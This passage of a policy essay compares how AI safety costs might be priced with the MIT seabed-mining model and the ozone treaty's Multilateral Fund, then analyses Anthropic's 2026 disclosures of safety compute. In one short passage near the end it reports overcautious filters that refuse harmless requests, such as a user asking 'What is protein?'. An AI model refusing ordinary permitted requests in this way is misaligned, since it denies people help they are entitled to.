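The model's funding was not neutral. Nyhart's group prepared the 1978 report for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, and MIT Sea Grant (1984) acknowledges that a successor also had support from the State Department. IIASA, by comparison, had funders in both East and West. A delegate from a developing country had good reason to distrust an American model of an industry in which American companies had a large stake.

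Openness probably mattered more. The follow-up report by Nyhart, Triantafyllou and colleagues (1982) lists the full 1978 study as 240 pages long and priced at ten dollars. The study gave the starting values of almost 200 variables, and users could change nearly all of them. A delegate who thought the nickel price was too low could enter a higher one and check whether the disputed fee still looked unaffordable. The baseline result of 18 percent also made it hard for the companies to claim that any payment would kill the industry, while the drop to 9.5 percent gave everyone else reason not to assume that it could bear whatever they asked.

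Doelling said the group had made more than 75 percent of the cost estimates independently of the consortia, in answer to the objection that the companies had supplied the numbers. The consortia did review drafts, as did banks, other technical schools, the US Bureau of Mines and NOAA. This kind of review is a good way to catch errors without opening anyone's accounts, but it catches them unevenly, because a company that wants low fees will complain only if the model makes mining look too cheap.

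Some delegates remained skeptical of this kind of modeling. Paul Bamela Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the committee responsible for the seabed, complained in September 1978 that the conference was adopting models and calculations based on fictitious data. In remarks published in the United Nations' *Informes de las Comisiones y Grupos de Negociación* (1978), he described delegates as spectators at an inconclusive contest between experts. He did not single out the MIT model. His complaint was still fair, since nobody knew what nickel would cost in the 1990s and the model could not predict it. But people who disagreed about the price could use the model to find out whether their disagreement affected the fee.

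Only a few people also had to be convinced, and a group that small can learn a cash-flow model well enough to challenge its assumptions. In April 1978, the conference set up a negotiating group on financial arrangements that any delegation could join, according to the United Nations' *Reports of the Committees and Negotiating Groups* (1978). The group's chairman, Tommy Koh of Singapore, recalls moving the talks from about 140 delegations to some 30 experts and then to four negotiators, from Argentina, Mauritius, Pakistan and the United States.

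It is hard to say how much the model contributed. The statement that it "helped to bring consensus" comes from Nyhart and Samarasan (1987), in *The Elements of Negotiation Management*, and Nyhart had led the work on the model. Sebenius argues more guardedly that a model that seems independent and credible lets adversaries abandon entrenched positions without appearing to concede to each other. On that reading, some delegates may have already wanted to compromise and used the model's results to justify doing so. The model would still have been useful in that case.

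Samarasan (1990), in *Negotiation as Discovery and Design*, sets stricter conditions, under which all parties should accept the use of models, understand them at some level and feel that the process belongs to them. He also warns that leaving the modelling to technical experts makes it look more objective than it is, because they are no better than politicians at ignoring their own interests. The MIT model does well on understanding but less well on ownership. Doelling's list of reviewers includes two US agencies and none from any other government. The other delegations could change the inputs, which gave them some control, but much less than helping to build the model would have.

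### Agreed, set aside and reopened

In 1979, the level of the Authority's revenues was "probably the only outstanding issue" in the terms for miners, according to a United Nations record of a plenary meeting. The negotiators settled it, but that did not save the wider bargain. Sebenius titles the part of *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* on these talks "Agreement in the Small, Disagreement in the Large". In April 1982 the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Later that year President Reagan announced that the United States would not sign it because of its seabed mining rules, according to the *Law of the Sea Forum* on the later agreement.

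In 1994 a further agreement removed the obstacles for most industrialised states, partly by setting aside the detailed financial terms. The numbers that delegates had carefully tested therefore never applied to a mine. The agreement kept general principles, which the International Seabed Authority (2017) summarised for a workshop: the system of payments should be fair, and rates should fall within the range that land-based miners pay, so that seabed miners gain no artificial advantage.

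The Authority later returned to MIT for a new model. Roth and Munoz Royo presented the work to its Council in *Update on Financial Payment Systems* (2018), including the choice between charges on the value of the metal and charges on profit. The model again tracks cash flow year by year, but reports separate returns for the company that collects the nodules and the company that refines them. One reason to separate them, according to notes from an MIT workshop, is that the Authority has no jurisdiction over the refiner, although the collector cannot succeed without one. Workshop participants only partly agreed on which refining process to assume. A briefing note for the Authority's working group, meant to be read with MIT's March 2019 report, set out three payment options.

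Seven years later, Berman, Owley and Broad (2026) report that states are still negotiating the regulations that would permit large-scale commercial mining. The three oppose such mining because it would put more pressure on damaged marine ecosystems. Greenpeace (2026) objects to how the plans for sharing the proceeds would affect developing states. MIT's model cannot settle either objection. Its scope, as described by the International Seabed Authority, includes the miner's spending on environmental studies and monitoring but not the cost of environmental damage. Sebenius warned in 1982 that models may be irrelevant where negotiators' basic values clash.

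### Which AI costs an outsider could estimate

Nyhart's group could estimate costs without the consortia's accounts because it could work them out from physical requirements and market prices. The depth of the water determines the length of the pipe and the power of the pumps, and suppliers sell pipes and pumps to anyone. About 70 percent of the capital investment went into processing on land, which presumably used technology similar to that of ordinary mining companies. An outside model can replace secret company data when engineers can estimate costs this way.

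A third party could probably estimate several AI safety costs. If a rule specifies a set of tests, an outsider can estimate how much compute they need and multiply it by the rental price of chips. Guards, secure server rooms, monitoring equipment, electricity and outside testers also have market prices. The cost of a filter that screens every answer is harder to estimate. Engineers can estimate the compute it uses per answer if they know the filter's size, but the total depends on how many answers the developer's model gives, which may be confidential.

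This kind of cost model would not work for the loss of AI performance, because no formula predicts how many harmless requests a given safeguard will cause a particular AI model to refuse. Somebody has to measure that on the AI model itself. The value of the capability research given up depends on discoveries that nobody has made, and the baseline depends on a company's private plans. Security against the most capable states has no proven design to price, and RAND judges it impossible at present.

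The cost of delay is harder to estimate for AI than for seabed mining. The MIT model could include it because a tonne of nickel sells for the same price whichever company mines it first, so a late miner mainly loses the return on idle ships and plant. An AI developer that waits also has idle chips and staff, and outsiders could estimate those costs. But it may also fall behind its rivals, and that loss depends on what they release in the meantime. If delay matters as much in AI as it did in the seabed results, a model limited to the costs that outsiders can estimate would make safety look much too cheap. Developers would be quick to point this out, but they would have no reason to correct errors that made safety look too expensive. To include the costs that outsiders can't estimate, negotiators would need the companies' own figures, which the companies could either disclose or keep secret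 while letting someone compute on them.

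## The ozone treaty: paying for agreed extra costs

The Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol pays factories in developing countries for the extra cost of giving up chemicals that damage the ozone layer, even though the factories know those costs better than the fund does. Governments adopted the Protocol in 1987 to eliminate chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, and similar chemicals. Most developed countries soon committed to cuts, but few developing countries did, according to *International Environment* (1997), testimony by the US General Accounting Office. The chemicals could not be eliminated without developing countries, so the parties agreed in London in 1990 to create the fund.

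By May 1997, 110 developing countries had joined. Money was not their only reason, because the treaty also restricted trade with countries outside it. By the end of 2025, the fund had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, according to the *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) by the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. The fund now also covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), replacement coolants that do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. Governments added HFCs to the treaty in 2016 through the Kigali Amendment.

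### What counts as an extra cost

*The Multilateral Fund* (Reed, 2011), a presentation from the fund's secretariat, defines incremental cost as the difference between the status quo and the world's environmental objective. GAO instead counts everything above what developing countries would have expected to spend as their economies grew without the Protocol. These definitions use different baselines in a country whose people are about to buy their first refrigerators, because the country has only a few factories now but would have many more in a future without the treaty.

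Incremental cost has caused much confusion at a separate fund, the Global Environment Facility. Its evaluation office, GEF IEO, found continuing disagreement over whether the concept was a way of reasoning or a numerical calculation. Almost two thirds of projects reported on only three of the six required aspects.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs*, which the ozone treaty's parties wrote, includes new equipment, patents and royalties, retraining, research to adapt a technology to local conditions, and the early retirement of working machinery. Higher running costs count only for a transition period. Applicants should choose the most cost-effective option, reviewers should look for double-counting, and the fund takes savings into account case by case. The list leaves much open to dispute, which is presumably why the treaty promises to pay "agreed"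 incremental costs.

### One factory

GAO's example of a typical project involves a refrigerator factory that uses CFCs as a coolant and to blow insulating foam. The amounts below are hypothetical, but the steps follow the fund's rules.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| New equipment | $1,000,000 |
| Less a machine the factory would have replaced anyway | −$150,000 |
| Patents, design and retraining | $200,000 |
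| Dearer chemicals during a two-year transition | $200,000 |
| Less savings on electricity | −$50,000 |
| Incremental cost | $1,200,000 |
| Eligible share, with 60 percent local ownership | $720,000 |

The second row follows from the baseline, because the factory would have bought one new machine without the treaty and the fund does not pay for it. The last row applies the rule on foreign ownership. If a multinational owns 40 percent of the factory, the fund covers only 60 percent of the incremental cost. The fund also reduces grants to factories that export much of their output to developed countries, but the factory in this example sells everything at home.

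The Executive Committee, which runs the fund, then applies a cost-effectiveness limit, which caps the grant per kilogram of chemical eliminated. If the factory uses 100 tonnes of CFCs a year, its grant would be $7.20 per kilogram. If the limit for its industry were $6 per kilogram, again a hypothetical figure, the grant could not exceed $600,000 and the owners would have to pay the other $600,000.

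One of four international agencies, such as the World Bank, prepares the application and hires outside experts to check the technology and the costs. The Multilateral Fund's secretariat compares the costs with past projects and suppliers' estimates. A subcommittee then examines the proposal before the Executive Committee decides. Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on this committee, and the two groups have equal voting power, so neither the payers nor the recipients can decide alone what counts as a cost. Biermann's *Financing environmental policies in the South* calls this equal voting power "almost revolutionary" in relations between rich and poor countries.

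GAO looked at ten projects approved in 1996 and found that reviewers had cut the funding requests for seven of them, by between 9 and almost 70 percent. The average cut was 48 percent, though two very large projects account for much of that. The request for one of the two fell from $8.91 to $2.80 per kilogram. An earlier study by the consultancy COWIconsult found cuts in 13 of 23 projects, with an overall average of 20 percent. Both samples are small, but they suggest that a fund without reviewers would have paid far too much.

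The fund was slower at getting results. Projects approved by May 1997 were supposed to end the use of about 84,000 tonnes of chemicals a year, weighted by the damage they do to ozone. By the end of 1996, factories had given up only about 20,500 tonnes. Some recipients tried to renegotiate after approval, and others waited for new regulations. Delays also arose when a business held back its conversion until the committee had approved its competitors' projects, a competitive concern similar to that in racing models of AI development.

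The fund's checks were also limited at first, and in 1997 it was still designing a standard report for completed projects. It now makes multi-year agreements with whole countries and measures progress against each country's treaty limits. A government can check imports and production of a chemical more easily than it can check what a factory owner would have done without the treaty.

### Who fills the fund

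To qualify for help, a developing country had to use less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons (chemicals used in firefighting) per person per year. Developed countries contribute according to the scale used to divide up the United Nations budget, adjusted so that no country pays more than 22 percent. This rule saves the parties from arguing about each country's share, but it doesn't guarantee payment. By January 1997, countries had paid about 80 percent of the $688 million due for 1991 to 1996. Eleven of the 49 contributors had paid nothing, most of them former Soviet states in economic trouble.

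Donors that promise to meet all agreed costs can still limit what they pay by agreeing to less, because the parties negotiate the total every three years. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Only $360 million of this is new money, and the rest is carried over from earlier years. The panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to an earlier allAfrica report, so the parties provided roughly half. The previous budget was a record $965 million. Judging by TEAP's list of past budgets, the new contributions are the smallest since the fund's first three years, even before adjusting for inflation.

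### How large a payment should be

In the two-country example from the acid rain treaties, equal cuts cost country A 400 and country B 1,200, while the cheapest cuts cost them 900 and 300. The cheaper plan costs A 500 more than equal cuts and saves B 900, so any payment from B to A between 500 and 900 leaves both better off. If B pays 700, A's net cost is 200 and B's is 1,000, so each saves 200 compared with equal cuts.

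Agreeing to pay incremental cost does not by itself settle where in this range the payment falls, because incremental cost depends on the baseline. Even if everyone agrees on every cost, the choice of baseline can change the payment by 400. If the baseline is the equal cuts that both countries would otherwise make, A's incremental cost is 500 and B keeps the entire saving of 400. If the baseline is a world without any treaty, which is how GAO describes the ozone fund's rule, A's incremental cost is the full 900. A then pays nothing, and B is no better off than under equal cuts.

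Exaggerating costs can also prevent a deal. Suppose the baseline is equal cuts and A claims that its larger cut will cost 1,100 instead of 900. Its request rises to 700, which B should still accept. If A claims 1,400, the request rises to 1,000, B refuses, and they lose the 400 they could have shared. A party that exaggerates does not know exactly how much the other is willing to pay.

### Paying people to look worse

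Any payment for improvement gives the recipient a reason to start from a worse position. The cuts GAO found show that applicants asked for more than reviewers would allow. Some applicants may have inflated their baselines to win payment, but others may have just included ineligible items or chosen expensive equipment, and the size of a cut does not reveal the reason for it.

The treaty's national limits create the same incentive. Under the Kigali Amendment, most developing countries' HFC limits are calculated from a baseline, which is their average use in 2020 to 2022 plus an allowance for an older group of coolants. Governments knew about the amendment from 2016, before those years began. A country that used an extra 100 tonnes in each of the three years would raise its baseline by 100 tonnes. It could then use 90 tonnes more after the 10 percent cut due in 2029, and 70 more after the 30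 percent cut due in 2035. A higher baseline can also increase the amount of phase-out that the fund pays for. This does not prove that countries padded their figures, since real growth in air conditioning would also raise them.

The best-known perverse incentive arose outside the fund, under the Clean Development Mechanism, a carbon-credit scheme attached to the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Factories that make the coolant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, an unwanted gas that warms the climate more than 14,000 times as much as carbon dioxide over a century. Under the scheme, factories in developing countries could destroy the gas and sell credits for the avoided warming. At an illustrative price of $5 per credit, destroying one tonne would bring in $70,000. If a factory produced three tonnes of HFC-23 with every 100 tonnes of coolant, the credits would add $2,100 to its income from each tonne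 of coolant. A factory whose coolant sold for less than that would earn more from destroying HFC-23 than from selling coolant, and would have good reason to produce more of both.

The scheme paid for the value of the harm avoided, which was far more than the cost of avoiding it. The Multilateral Fund now pays for HFC-23 destruction too, according to the Zawya press release *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*. A grant that covers only the cost of destruction gives a factory much less reason to produce extra gas, as long as the reviewers estimate that cost correctly.

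Governments can also check HFC-23 emissions without relying on anyone's accounts, because scientists can measure the gas in the air. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) describes concern that reported emissions do not match the atmospheric estimates. The parties have also had to respond to unexpected emissions of CFC-11, which developing countries were supposed to have phased out by 2010. Scientists can tell from the measurements that some reported figures are wrong, but they can't always tell who reported them.

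Nothing similar would expose a false report about AI safety. A fund for AI could also repeat the mistake with HFC-23 if it paid developers for each dangerous capability they removed from a model. A developer could then earn more by training dangerous capabilities into a model and removing them.

### Who would qualify in AI

Nobody has created such a fund for AI, and the ozone fund's rules would fit badly. The companies that would bear most of the cost are among the richest in the world. A version of the 0.3 kilogram rule would select the countries with the least compute per person, which have few frontier developers and therefore few of these costs. China does not fit the usual division between rich payers and poor recipients. It had received 26 percent of the ozone fund's money by 1997, more than any other country, and it now has several leading AI developers. If an AI fund copied the ozone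 treaty's list of developing countries, American taxpayers could end up paying for safety tests at Chinese companies that compete with American ones, which Congress would be unlikely to approve.

A test based on the company's wealth would exclude nearly every frontier developer, which may be right. People who live with the risk would reasonably object to paying a rich company to stop creating it, and a government that joins an agreement can order its companies to comply. The ozone fund paid factories because their governments might otherwise not have joined the treaty. Governments with frontier developers could also refuse to join an AI agreement, but a grant for safety testing is too small to change their minds. They would care more about whether their rivals were complying, or perhaps about access to technology and a share of AI's benefits.

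Grants make more sense for smaller developers and for governments that cannot yet carry out inspections. By 1997 the ozone fund had spent just over $15 million on 97 projects to build national offices and regulations in 81 countries, or about $155,000 per project. An AI testing institute would cost far more because it needs scarce staff and compute, but its budget would be easier to work out than a developer's incremental cost.

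### Pricing a test that a developer would have run anyway

Suppose a rule requires tests that cost $10 million for each new model. A careful developer had already planned to spend $8 million on them, so its incremental cost is $2 million. A less careful developer had planned to spend $2 million, so its incremental cost is $8 million. If the careful developer secretly cuts its planned spending to $2 million before the fund begins, it can also claim $8 million. It would receive an extra $6 million without doing any more testing than the rule requires.

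The fund could instead pay each developer $5 million. The total would be the same as if both had told the truth, and neither could gain by planning to do less. But the payment would be $3 million less than the less careful developer's extra cost and $3 million more than the careful one's. Among rich companies, that seems acceptable in return for removing the incentive to lie, but it would be less acceptable for a small developer that could not afford the shortfall.

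If a fund used the unilateral promises in published safety policies, such as Anthropic's, as its baseline and paid only for safety costs beyond them, every developer would have a reason to promise less. The fund would then be paying companies to withdraw their existing commitments, which is worse than having no fund.

Other rules of the ozone fund would also be hard to apply to AI. The fund is supposed to take savings into account, but a developer can easily hide the commercial value of safety work that also makes its model more reliable. The fund pays higher running costs only during a transition, whereas each new AI model may need new tests. The HFC negotiations provide a partial precedent for repeated funding. Under principles published by the Ozone Secretariat, factories that had switched to HFCs to replace older chemicals can receive money to switch again, even if they paid for the first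 switch themselves. A similar rule would keep careful AI developers from losing future support because they acted early.

The cost-effectiveness limit has no obvious counterpart for AI. The ozone fund can compare two projects by dollars per kilogram because the damage per kilogram of each chemical is known. An AI fund could know that one test costs $1 million and another $5 million, but not which prevents more harm.

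The least bad baseline is probably what each developer spent on safety before anyone expected to be paid. Developers cannot change that spending afterwards, although they can relabel it, and the baseline will go out of date as models change. A fund that used this baseline would need to know what each developer was already spending.

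## What AI developers' accounts show about safety spending

Two disclosures by Anthropic in 2026 are probably the closest thing to a public record of what a frontier developer already spends on safety. In September, the company estimated that safety took about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development (R&D) during one week in July. The accounts it published in October for a planned share sale include its total spending on compute. Neither disclosure gives the amount of money spent on safety. Estimating that amount requires combining the two, and the result depends on what counts as safety work and on what the 6 percent is a share of.

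### One week in July

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* appeared on 17 September, a few days after the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down together. It covers the share of Anthropic's R&D that AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. The compute breakdown is a snapshot of 13 to 20 July. Its safety category included alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

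A single week makes an unreliable baseline because safety's share of R&D compute can change even when safety work doesn't. Suppose safety projects use six units of compute every week. In a week when a large training run brings the R&D total to 100 units, safety's share is 6 percent. If the run ends and Anthropic uses those chips to serve customers, leaving 60 units for R&D, the share rises to 10 percent. Anthropic also expects its numbers to change if developers coordinate on slowing down. The company had less reason to overstate its safety work that week, because nobody yet expected to be paid for it, though it did have a reputation to protect.

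### Work that serves both purposes

Many projects are both safety and capability research, so someone has to decide how to classify them. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters) that Anthropic counted compute that advanced the two equally as capability work, and called its figures conservative for that reason. This rule applies only to equal splits, which suggests that Anthropic labelled other projects by whichever purpose was larger. If so, a project that was mostly about safety but also improved the model would count entirely as safety.

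How much the rule matters depends on how much safety and capability work overlap. A hypothetical developer divides 100 units of research compute as follows: 3 for pure safety work, 3 for work that is mainly safety, 4 for work that serves both equally, 10 for work that is mainly capability but helps safety, and 80 for pure capability work.

| Rule | Safety share |
|---|---|
| Only work with no capability benefit counts as safety | 3 percent |
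| Larger purpose decides, and ties count as capability | 6 percent |
| Larger purpose decides, and ties count as safety | 10 percent |
| Any work with a safety benefit counts as safety | 20 percent |

The developer does the same work in every row. Anthropic's rule is conservative compared with the last two, but Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a stricter one in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Under their proposal, companies would publish regular, audited reports of how they use their compute, and compute would count as capability work if it has any positive effect on capability, even if it also helps safety. In the example, a developer that switched from Anthropic's apparent rule to this one would immediately halve its reported safety share.

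Dean and Larsen make the rule this strict because they want to verify a slowdown. If a company can label useful capability work as safety, it can promise to slow down and then continue that work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, similarly argue that it is much better to label harmless work as capability work than to miss real capability work. They consider counting everything an AI company does as capability work, which would be simple and hard to cheat, but they prefer a narrower definition, partly because it lets companies use their remaining compute to improve safety. They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible.

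The strict rule makes sense for a speed limit but suits a comparison of safety costs less well. Because it leans towards classifying work as capability, it will understate what a developer spends on safety, and the small projects it ignores may include much of the safety work. However, it also makes capability work harder to relabel as safety. Negotiators could perhaps ask for two totals, one for pure safety work and one for all work with a substantial safety purpose, and treat the true cost as lying between them.

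An auditor would still have to check the labels. Dean and Larsen want each report to describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capability category. The company would choose these at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it uses. Dean and Larsen estimate that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. That is accurate enough to tell whether a developer has halved its capability research. But if they mean 6 percent of all compute, the possible error is about as large as the safety budget negotiators would be trying to measure.

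### What the 12 percent measures

Anthropic published a second safety figure, 12 percent, and reporters disagree about what it measures. Soni, Infobae and the Israeli business newspaper Globes, in *אנתרופיק מציגה*, describe it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-led R&D. Ghaffary writes in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that between 6 and 12 percent of computing resources goes to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes 12 percent as AI-driven work's share of all R&D compute, which would not measure safety spending.

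The first reading is very likely correct. Three outlets adopted it within days of the announcement, and Ghaffary's range also fits it, although "monitoring" suggests watching models in use rather than doing research. Only EconoTimes gave the other reading, and it published more than five weeks later.

On the first reading, the two figures together limit how much compute AI-led research could have used. If it used a fraction p of all R&D compute, and safety took a share q of the rest, then

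0.06 = 0.12p + q(1 − p)

Since q cannot be negative, p cannot be more than about one half. If p were one fifth, safety would have taken 4.5 percent of the compute in research that people led. People presumably still launch the largest training runs, which use enormous amounts of compute and so lower safety's share of everything that people lead. That would explain the figure at least as plausibly as the idea that Claude does more for safety than the staff do.

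### Turning 6 percent into dollars

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its S-1, the document American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that in the first half of the year the company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure and took in $16.286 billion in revenue.

The filing does not break the compute bill down by project. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides it among training, research and customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The article works out a rough division from other lines in the accounts. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, or at most 27 percent of the compute bill, compared with at most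 44 percent a year earlier. Free access to Claude cost up to an estimated $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude, including an unspecified amount for safety research.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year. Adding this loss to revenue gives a third total, operating costs of about $16.98 billion, so "6 percent on safety" could mean any of three amounts.

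| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Total | 6 percent of it |
|---|---|---|
| Training, research and internal use | $5.93 billion | $356 million |
| All compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | $537 million |
| All operating costs | $16.98 billion | $1,019 million |

Anthropic's estimate refers to roughly what the first row covers. On that basis, safety research accounted for about 4 percent of its compute bill and 2 percent of its operating costs. Applying the 6 percent figure to the company's whole budget would overstate its spending on safety research almost threefold.

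Even $356 million is a rough guess. It assumes that one week in July was typical of the six months before it, and that a given share of compute equals the same share of spending, although an hour on an old chip costs less than an hour on a new one. The first row probably includes some ordinary office use of Claude that Anthropic would not call R&D. If free access cost less than the maximum, research accounts for more of the bill, and the safety figure could be as high as $394 million.

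The larger problem is that these figures cover only compute, and safety research also needs people. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts the company's headcount at about 5,300. If a tenth of those employees worked on safety and each cost $1 million a year (both numbers are invented), half a year of their time would cost $265 million, not far below the compute spending.

The 6 percent probably also leaves out the filters that screen customers' requests, since these run alongside the product. Dean and Larsen put these filters in a separate category. In their made-up company report, safety research takes 4 percent of all compute, capability research 64 percent and the filters another 4 percent. Safety would then be 6 percent of research compute, as at Anthropic, but 4 percent of all compute without the filters and 8 percent with them.

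Totals need the same care when Gan compares two sources of extra safety compute, customers and capability research, by how much service customers would lose. The larger the share of compute that already goes to capability research, the less a cut there delays progress and the less customers lose. If customers could immediately use all the chips that research no longer needs once the frontier is finished, they would lose less from a cut to research when its share is above 64 percent. Gan points out that at least 73 percent of one frontier lab's compute spending in 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and concludes that the extra safety compute should come from research.

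But people who use Claude for free are also customers for this purpose, and safety research is not capability research. Subtracting the highest estimate of spending on free access leaves 66 percent, and subtracting the 6 percent of that remainder spent on safety leaves about 62 percent, just under Gan's threshold. With no spending on free access, the figure would be 69 percent, so the accounts don't show whether the share is above or below the threshold.

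Anthropic published the July snapshot for a public worried about AI, and the S-1 for people deciding whether to buy its shares. Mowshowitz, who read the S-1 closely, thinks Anthropic plays down in it how much it is willing to give up for safety. Anthropic has some reason to make its safety effort look large in the snapshot, which came out in September, and inexpensive in the S-1, which followed in October. Dean and Larsen recommend that developers publish their compute figures where false reporting is punished, such as in their financial disclosures. Investors and the public would then see the same number, and the company could get into legal trouble for making it up.

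### What other developers disclose

OpenAI has no public accounts of this kind. It filed confidentially for a share sale and has postponed its listing until next year. In 2023 it promised a fifth of the compute it had then secured to alignment research, but the promise does not show how much was used. Its recent publications concern capability. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, describes its release of figures for how well successive models predict text before they receive further training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this as a measure that all developers could share, and acknowledged that it gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. The measure does not cover safety spending, though one observer argued that it is better than compute for setting a common pace, because much of the recent acceleration seems to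 come from using compute more efficiently.

Google, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers do not appear to have published any figure for safety's share of their compute. Negotiators comparing developers today would have to use public evidence, such as published research.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates the share of safety work in 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Lennart Finke used a Google model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time. Anthropic's share fell steadily, while OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's rose slightly. Finke took this as a sign that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company rests mostly on what it published around 2023. However, the companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did,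 and Finke admits that the link between publications and real effort is dubious.

Readers found serious problems with the data. The count missed many of Anthropic's safety posts, which are on a separate alignment site. DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with frontier language models, which lowers its safety share but doesn't reflect how it develops those models. Most importantly, the companies rarely publish research that would help a rival build a better model, so a developer could double its secret capability research without changing its safety share by this measure. Weighting papers by the number of authors, as Finke suggests, would help with their unequal size but wouldn't account for unpublished papers.

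| Developer | Measure | Period | Who measured it | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safety's share of R&D compute: about 6 percent | 13–20 July 2026 | Anthropic | Staff, delay, work that serves both purposes equally, probably filters |
| Anthropic | Safety's share of compute in AI-led R&D: about 12 percent | 13–20 July 2026 | Anthropic | Research that people led |
| Anthropic | Paying customers' share of compute spending: at most 27 percent | January–June 2026 | Tom's Hardware, from the S-1 | Any division between safety and capability |
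| OpenAI | How well its models predict text | Several generations of models | OpenAI | Safety, compute and later training |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Safety's share of publications | From 2016, 2021 and 2023 respectively, to 2025 | Finke | Unpublished research, size of projects |

This table does not provide enough information to rank the developers. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute and that outside auditors check the reports. If all companies used the same categories, negotiators could compare how much compute each one devotes to each category, but they still would not know what that compute achieved.

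### Why a safety budget is a poor measure of safety

Spending is a sensible measure of what safety costs, but it is misleading as evidence of how safe a developer is, because good safety work can be very cheap. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude an open-ended safety research problem. They worked for a combined 800 hours, used about $18,000 of compute and closed 97 percent of the performance gap that the task measured. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of it in a week. This is one task, and the evidence comes from the company selling the model, so it is a weak basis for generalising. Still, a hundred such projects would cost $1.8 million, which would hardly show in the compute accounts because it is about 0.03 percent of what Anthropic spent on training, research and internal compute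 in the first half of the year.

Safety spending can even fall as protection improves. Earlier this year Anthropic replaced the system that screens requests to its models. The new one catches harmful requests more reliably and costs far less to run, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A competitor that kept an older, less reliable filter would report higher safety spending but provide worse protection. If a treaty rewarded spending, that competitor would have little reason to upgrade.

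Growth in compute also distorts the share. By Tom's Hardware's estimates, Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold in a year, from at least $1.2 billion to at least $5.93 billion. If a developer grew at that rate and kept its safety budget fixed, its safety share would drop from 6 percent to 1.2 percent, and critics would accuse it of abandoning safety. To hold the share at 6 percent, it would have to spend five times as much on safety. Whether it should depends on the kind of safety research. Gan's model assumes that progress in safety depends on the share of compute it receives, not the amount, which supports keeping the share fixed. That seems right for methods that researchers must test again on each larger model, but the cost of an $18,000 project does not rise fivefold when the developer buys more chips.

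Anthropic is right to caution that safety research usually needs less compute than training a large model. Its split of R&D compute, 6 percent for safety and 94 percent for other work, is therefore an unreliable measure of its priorities. Researcher hours would probably be a better one, though the same disputes would arise over which work counts as safety.

Some of the largest costs of safety are not recorded as safety spending. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. If Anthropic used the idle chips to serve customers, its accounts would show more revenue and no safety cost. Overcautious filters also lose business, and that loss is not recorded as safety spending either. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a user who asked it "What is protein?" triggered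 the filters and got a weaker model instead.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's list of decisions that he says helped safety and were commercially costly. The list includes strict biological safeguards, the delay of a model called Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were expensive, but suspects that other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. For a treaty that pays incremental costs, whether he is right matters more than how expensive the decisions were. If Anthropic would have delayed Mythos even without safety concerns, for example because it was short of chips, the delay has no incremental cost, however much revenue the company lost.

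## What individual safety measures cost

To price a rule, negotiators need the cost of each measure it requires, and a company's total safety spending can't supply that. Developers pay for some measures once, for others with every new model, and for others each time a customer sends a request. For a developer that works at safety level s, a simple yearly cost function is

C(s) = K(s) + m · [T(s) + A(s)] + q · w(s) + L(s) + D(s)

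where m is the number of new models that year and q the number of requests.

| Part | What it covers | Natural unit |
|---|---|---|
| K | Protecting models from theft and keeping them contained | Money per year |
| T | Testing before release | Staff hours and compute per model |
| A | Safety training | Compute per model |
| w | Filtering for misuse | Extra compute per request |
| L | Lost performance, including harmless requests refused | Test scores, share of requests |
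| D | Delay | Weeks |

The last two must be converted into money before being added to the rest. The parts also overlap. A developer that stops training for two weeks while its engineers improve security could report the engineers' wages under both K and D, so the total would count them twice.

### Filters

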